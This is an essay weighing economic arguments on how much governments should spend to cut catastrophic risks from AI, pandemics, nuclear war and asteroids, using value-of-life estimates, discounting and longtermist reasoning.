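One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). The first few billion could be far more useful than the last. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent carefully on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves 3,400 American lives on average, worth $34 billion at the official value of a life. The same $1 billion is worth about $68,000 in added safety on Tarsney's deliberately cautious figure. Both calculations count only Americans alive today.

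Spending could also increase the risk from AI. In the forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten), one commenter points out that many people who work on reducing this risk accuse one another of increasing it, and fears that spending $100 billion a year might do net harm. In Jones's model, by contrast, more spending can only lower the risk.

### What did we pay for Covid and asteroids?

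Jones supports his conclusion by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people limited their activities, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so he suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile.

He admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount, and it was much less than his method would have recommended. He and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44% of them. If the lost output prevented as many deaths as the pandemic caused, Americans gave up about $1.1 million for each life saved, at today's incomes. The response to Covid shows that a society will make a large sacrifice to prevent deaths, but it doesn't confirm the $10 million figure.

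People who stayed at home protected themselves as well as others, whereas a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the published comment on the paper, Judith Chevalier therefore considers a closer parallel to AI, a large asteroid that could kill everyone and that no country can deflect only for its own citizens.

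She estimates that the United States will have spent at most $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids, including a 2022 test in which NASA changed the path of a harmless one. Without these efforts, the yearly chance of an impact that devastates the country would be about 2.4 in a million. If the programme halves that chance, it saves about 4,000 American lives on average over ten years, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones values a life at $7.5 million, after reducing the standard figure because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives.

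A low price per life does not prove that Americans place a low value on life, since someone who buys a loaf for $3 might have been willing to pay $10. Chevalier's inference works only if spending more would have bought more safety at the same price, which she assumes. She also counts a smaller asteroid that hits the United States as killing the whole population. Counting only the largest asteroids raises the price to about $1.2 million per life, still far below Jones's figure.

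Chevalier accepts that his figures may be a good guide to what governments should spend, but she doubts they will spend it. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, yet the budget stayed small. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend hardly anything. The problem may be worse with AI, because a country that slows down gives up income, and its rivals can profit by speeding up.

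### Is ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough?

The strongest case for government action that does not depend on future generations is Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They list specific projects, rather than assume how effective spending is in general, and apply the test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

They start with Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or about 1.85% per decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill more than half of the world's population, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

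The proposed projects include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect all of them together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

- The average American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
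- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% for ten years lowers this to $646 billion, as if all the benefit came at the end.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The projects pass the test even though each step uses a cautious figure. With what Shulman and Thornley consider better estimates (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are 20 times the costs.

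The weakest part of their argument is the estimated reduction in risk. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of our world, and they think it plausible that the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The result depends on that figure, which nobody can check. If the true reduction were 0.05 percentage points, the projects would fail the cautious version of the test.

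Only a small part of this budget is for AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, about a three-hundredth of what 1% of GDP a year would provide. Even on the cautious assumptions, that $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 65,000. It is much easier to justify than spending $310 billion a year.

In the online discussion *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, a critic (evidently Ord, since he describes *The Precipice* as his own book) points out that smaller countries would reach a different answer. Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and, he thinks, values a life at about a fifth as much, so the benefits to Britain would be one twenty-fifth as large. Even the more favourable benefit-cost ratio of 20 to 1 would fall to 0.8, and Britain would not fund the projects on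 its own. He adds that if the whole list only just passes, the weakest projects on it probably fail. Thornley replies that each project would plausibly pass on less cautious assumptions, and that countries could share the cost. The critic answers that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, which weakens any argument that relies on them.

### What can longtermism add?

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments to adopt the policy that cost-benefit analysis supports, and to spend no more than citizens are willing to pay. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it.

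They also argue that little would be lost by stopping earlier. The best projects already pass the ordinary test, and each makes the others less useful. Suppose that an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would lower it by only another quarter of a point.

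There is still a role for longtermism, because some projects do little for people alive today. The main example is a refuge in which a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild. Suppose a refuge holds 10,000 people and the chance of needing it is 1% per decade. It would save an average of 100 of today's people per decade, so if it costs $1.65 billion a year, each life saved costs $165 million. No agency would approve that for the occupants' sake. But the refuge would cost each American only $5 a year, and Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade people to contribute it for the sake of later generations. They cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers also told them to suppose that future life would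 be much better.

The critic in the discussion objects that leaders don't have to wait for public opinion. Governments have sometimes acted on moral grounds before most voters agreed, as some did when they ended slavery. He also denies that caring about future people commits anyone to extreme sacrifices, because longtermists can accept limits on what the present generation must give up. Thornley agrees that some longtermist arguments avoid extremes, but says a government can't use them to work out how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars. It can do so with cost-benefit analysis, but only if someone can estimate the reduction.

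### Which decisions still depend on the far future?

A donor who can help people anywhere has cheaper ways to save lives than an American agency does. Bednets save a life for about $4,000. If Shulman and Thornley's projects save five million lives worldwide on average, each life costs $80,000, or $16,000 on their preferred estimate of the risk reduction. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's optimistic figure, AI safety work costs about $12,500 for each living person it saves. So present lives may justify government spending on AI safety, but a donor who counts only present lives would still save more of them by buying bednets.

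Counting future lives also justifies spending more than living people would want to spend on their own safety. Suppose that once the cheap projects are done, another $100 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. That would save 8,000 living people on average, at $12.5 million each. American agencies usually pay less than that to save a life, and most countries could afford far less. If extinction would also prevent 10¹⁴ future lives, the cost falls to $1,000 a life.

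Concern for the far future can change priorities even when the budget is fixed. On Ord's figures, full-scale nuclear war is half as likely this century as an AI catastrophe, so it should be a major concern for anyone trying to save people alive today. But he puts the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1%, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect longtermists to move money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics. They also warn that a nuclear war could leave the survivors more vulnerable to a later catastrophe.

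A cost-benefit analysis that counts only deaths misses disasters that kill nobody. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a small group will use AI to take permanent control. People alive now would live as well as before, but every later generation would live half as well as it otherwise could. Someone who counts only people alive now would pay nothing to prevent this, while someone who counts everyone equally would think it almost as bad as a 0.5% chance of extinction. Discounting at 3% a year gives an answer close to the first, because everything after the first century then has only 5% of the weight of an endless future. In practice, such a group would probably mistreat living people too, which gives people alive now some reason to prevent the takeover. But they have much less reason to care what values an AI will enforce in 300 years, as long as it treats them well.

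The two views conflict most directly over delay, because people can die before the benefits arrive. Suppose that waiting 20 years would lower the risk from superintelligence from 10% to 9%. Even at today's death rate, about 15% of the people now alive would die during the wait. If a successful superintelligence could have saved them, waiting would be very bad for people now alive, as Bostrom's models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imply. Someone who gives full weight to a vast future would still strongly favor waiting.

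This conflict arises only if superintelligence would make lives much longer. If it would only make people richer, the living would gain little from hurrying. In Jones's earlier model with η = 2, living people who don't discount would accept at most a 4.8% risk of extinction for a singularity that leaves the death rate unchanged. At a risk of 9% or 10%, they would prefer no singularity, so they would lose nothing from a 20-year delay.
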